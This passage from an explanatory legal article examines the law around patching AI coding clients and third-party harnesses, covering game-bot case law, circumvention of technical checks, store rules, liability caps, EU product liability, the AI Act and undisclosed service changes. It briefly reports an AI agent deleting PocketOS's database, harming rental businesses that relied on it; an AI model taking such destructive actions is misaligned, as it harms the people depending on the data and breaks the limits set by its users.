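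A company that sends requests through customers' Claude logins after receiving a similar letter would therefore be taking a serious risk in the Ninth Circuit. The risk is less certain for the maker of a harness that runs on the customer's own computer, because the customer sends the requests and the maker may never contact Anthropic's server. No court has decided whether that difference matters for an AI subscription.

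In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), the same court considered a program sold by MDY that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically. Blizzard prohibited such programs and used a tool called Warden to detect them. The court ruled that players who broke this rule breached their contract but didn't infringe copyright, because the rule had nothing to do with copying the game.

MDY still lost on another point. American law forbids selling tools designed to get past a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Warden controlled access to the live experience of the game, so selling MDY's program, which avoided Warden's detection, was illegal. Warden didn't control access to the code on the player's own disk, because the player could read that code anyway.

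If a provider used client attestation, someone who sold a tool to defeat it might face the same kind of claim. The provider would have to identify the copyrighted work that the check protects. This is harder for a chat assistant than for a game, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI both assign their rights in the model's answers to the user. The prompts in an unlocked program file are in much the same position as the game code on the player's disk. These arguments rely on analogy, and other appeals courts have interpreted the ban on circumvention more narrowly.

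Galoob v. Nintendo (1992) is an American counterpart to Datel. The Ninth Circuit allowed the sale of the Game Genie, which changed values that a game cartridge sent to the console. The effects were temporary and left the cartridge unchanged. Someone who writes a patch can't rely on that reasoning, because a patch leaves a changed copy of the program on the disk. The statutory right to adapt a program belongs to the owner of a copy, and in MDY the court treated players as licence holders, not owners. Claude Code subscribers may well be in the same position.

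Anthropic has used copyright against people who publish Claude Code's source. In April 2025, it sent GitHub a takedown notice over a developer's readable reconstruction of the code. After an npm release exposed the source at the end of March 2026, Anthropic sent another notice, and GitHub removed thousands of repositories. Anthropic said the scale of the removal was an accident and withdrew most of the request. A takedown notice is only one party's claim, so these notices don't establish that patching a private copy is infringement.

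### Rules for extensions and userscripts

Extension developers must also follow the browser stores' rules. Google requires each extension in the Chrome Web Store to have a single, narrow purpose, request only the access it needs and use personal data only for disclosed purposes. It also prohibits extensions that help users bypass paywalls or login restrictions. Mozilla requires an extension to get the user's explicit consent for features that users wouldn't expect from its description.

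Caveman Mode could meet all these conditions. The ad blockers that recorded AI chats broke the rule on disclosed purposes, so Google could remove them regardless of OpenAI's terms. A store's approval also doesn't mean the AI provider has agreed to the modification.

Greasy Fork requires authors to post readable code, but a userscript from another website may not have to meet any such rule.

### Who answers for harm?

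The providers' contracts put most of the responsibility on the user. Anthropic's terms make subscribers responsible for everything they submit and for any action Claude takes as a result. OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for what its agent features do on their behalf and require them to provide suitable oversight. If a patched client deletes a user's files, the user will find it hard to get much compensation from the provider.

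| Provider | Most the provider will pay under its American or general consumer terms | For someone paying $200 a month for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The last six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $1,200 |
| OpenAI | The last 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $2,400 |
| Google | The last 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $2,400 |

These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and Google's do not cover gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Anthropic also requires ordinary subscribers to cover its losses if they break the terms, while OpenAI and Google require this only of businesses and organisations.

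Some business customers could also lose legal protection by modifying the client. OpenAI promises to defend API and Enterprise customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone else's rights. This promise does not apply if the customer disabled relevant safety features, or if the claim arises because the customer combined the output with another company's product. A firm that moves its programmers to a third-party harness may want to check whether it is still covered.

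These contracts can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to them. When an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, the rental businesses that depended on it hadn't agreed to Anthropic's terms. They could bring claims against PocketOS under their own contracts with it, and perhaps against others for negligence. Courts have long handled negligence cases, but they have rarely had to divide blame among a user, a harness maker and a model provider.

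Someone who writes a malicious extension is the easiest to hold liable, since stealing data is unlawful whatever the licence says. If a free script contains an honest mistake, its licence usually disclaims liability, and the user would still have to prove that the author was careless.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that enter the market after December 9, 2026, will make some claims easier. It treats software as a product, and an injured person needs to prove a defect but not carelessness. It also covers the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally, which could include a deleted personal inbox but not a company's customer database. The directive exempts free open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, which probably protects most hobbyists. A company that substantially modifies a product and sells the result can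 be liable as its manufacturer.

### Does a changed prompt count as modifying the AI?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as its new provider only if the modification is large. The suggested threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original. Changing a prompt or harness involves no training, so it falls well below that threshold. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU Court of Justice could disagree.

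A prompt or harness can change a *system*, however, and this matters mainly for uses that the Act classes as high-risk. A recruitment firm that connects a general assistant to its own harness and has it rank job applicants has given the system a new, high-risk purpose. The firm can then take on the provider's duties, even though the model is unchanged. A firm can also take on these duties by substantially changing a system that was already high-risk, if the original provider hadn't planned for the change and it affects the system's compliance.

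The Act's duties for organisations using AI don't apply to people who use an assistant for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who patches Claude Code for a hobby project therefore faces little legal risk under the Act.

### Undisclosed changes to a paid service

Companies also modify their own products. Anthropic reserves the right to change its services at any time without notice. In its American terms, Google promises reasonable notice of material changes that harm the user, except in urgent cases. OpenAI's notice clause covers harmful changes to its terms. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI also acknowledges a legal guarantee for consumers in the European Economic Area.

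EU law protects these consumers even when a provider's terms reserve a general right to change the service. Under the Digital Content Directive, a digital service has to match the contract and what people can reasonably expect from it, taking into account the company's public statements. A provider can change a continuing service beyond what is needed to meet that standard only if the contract states a valid reason and the provider clearly informs the customer. If the change causes more than minor harm, the customer can usually end the contract. An older European version of Google's *Terms of Service* includes almost the same promise.

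A French or German subscriber could argue that Anthropic owed them clear notice when it lowered Claude Code's default effort in March. Anthropic could reply that it showed a dialog, that users could restore the old setting and that it had never promised a particular amount of reasoning. A reworded system prompt would be a weaker basis for a complaint, since most such edits have no noticeable effect on customers. No court appears to have applied the Directive to such changes.

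In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A company that sells access to a named model and secretly provides a cheaper one would be an obvious case for it to pursue. ChatGPT's safety router is a much less obvious case, because OpenAI had announced the general plan and given a safety reason for it. A contract clause that allows the company to change its product doesn't permit false advertising about the current version, but it makes it harder to argue that customers expected the product to stay the same.

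Consumer authorities have acted over hidden changes to other technology. In 2020, Apple agreed to pay €25 million in France because it hadn't told iPhone owners that software updates could slow down phones with older batteries. The slowdown was meant to prevent sudden shutdowns, but that didn't excuse Apple's failure to tell owners about it. The settlement is only a rough guide to how an authority would treat a hidden change to Claude or ChatGPT, because people owned those phones, whereas an AI subscriber pays for a service that the provider openly says will change.
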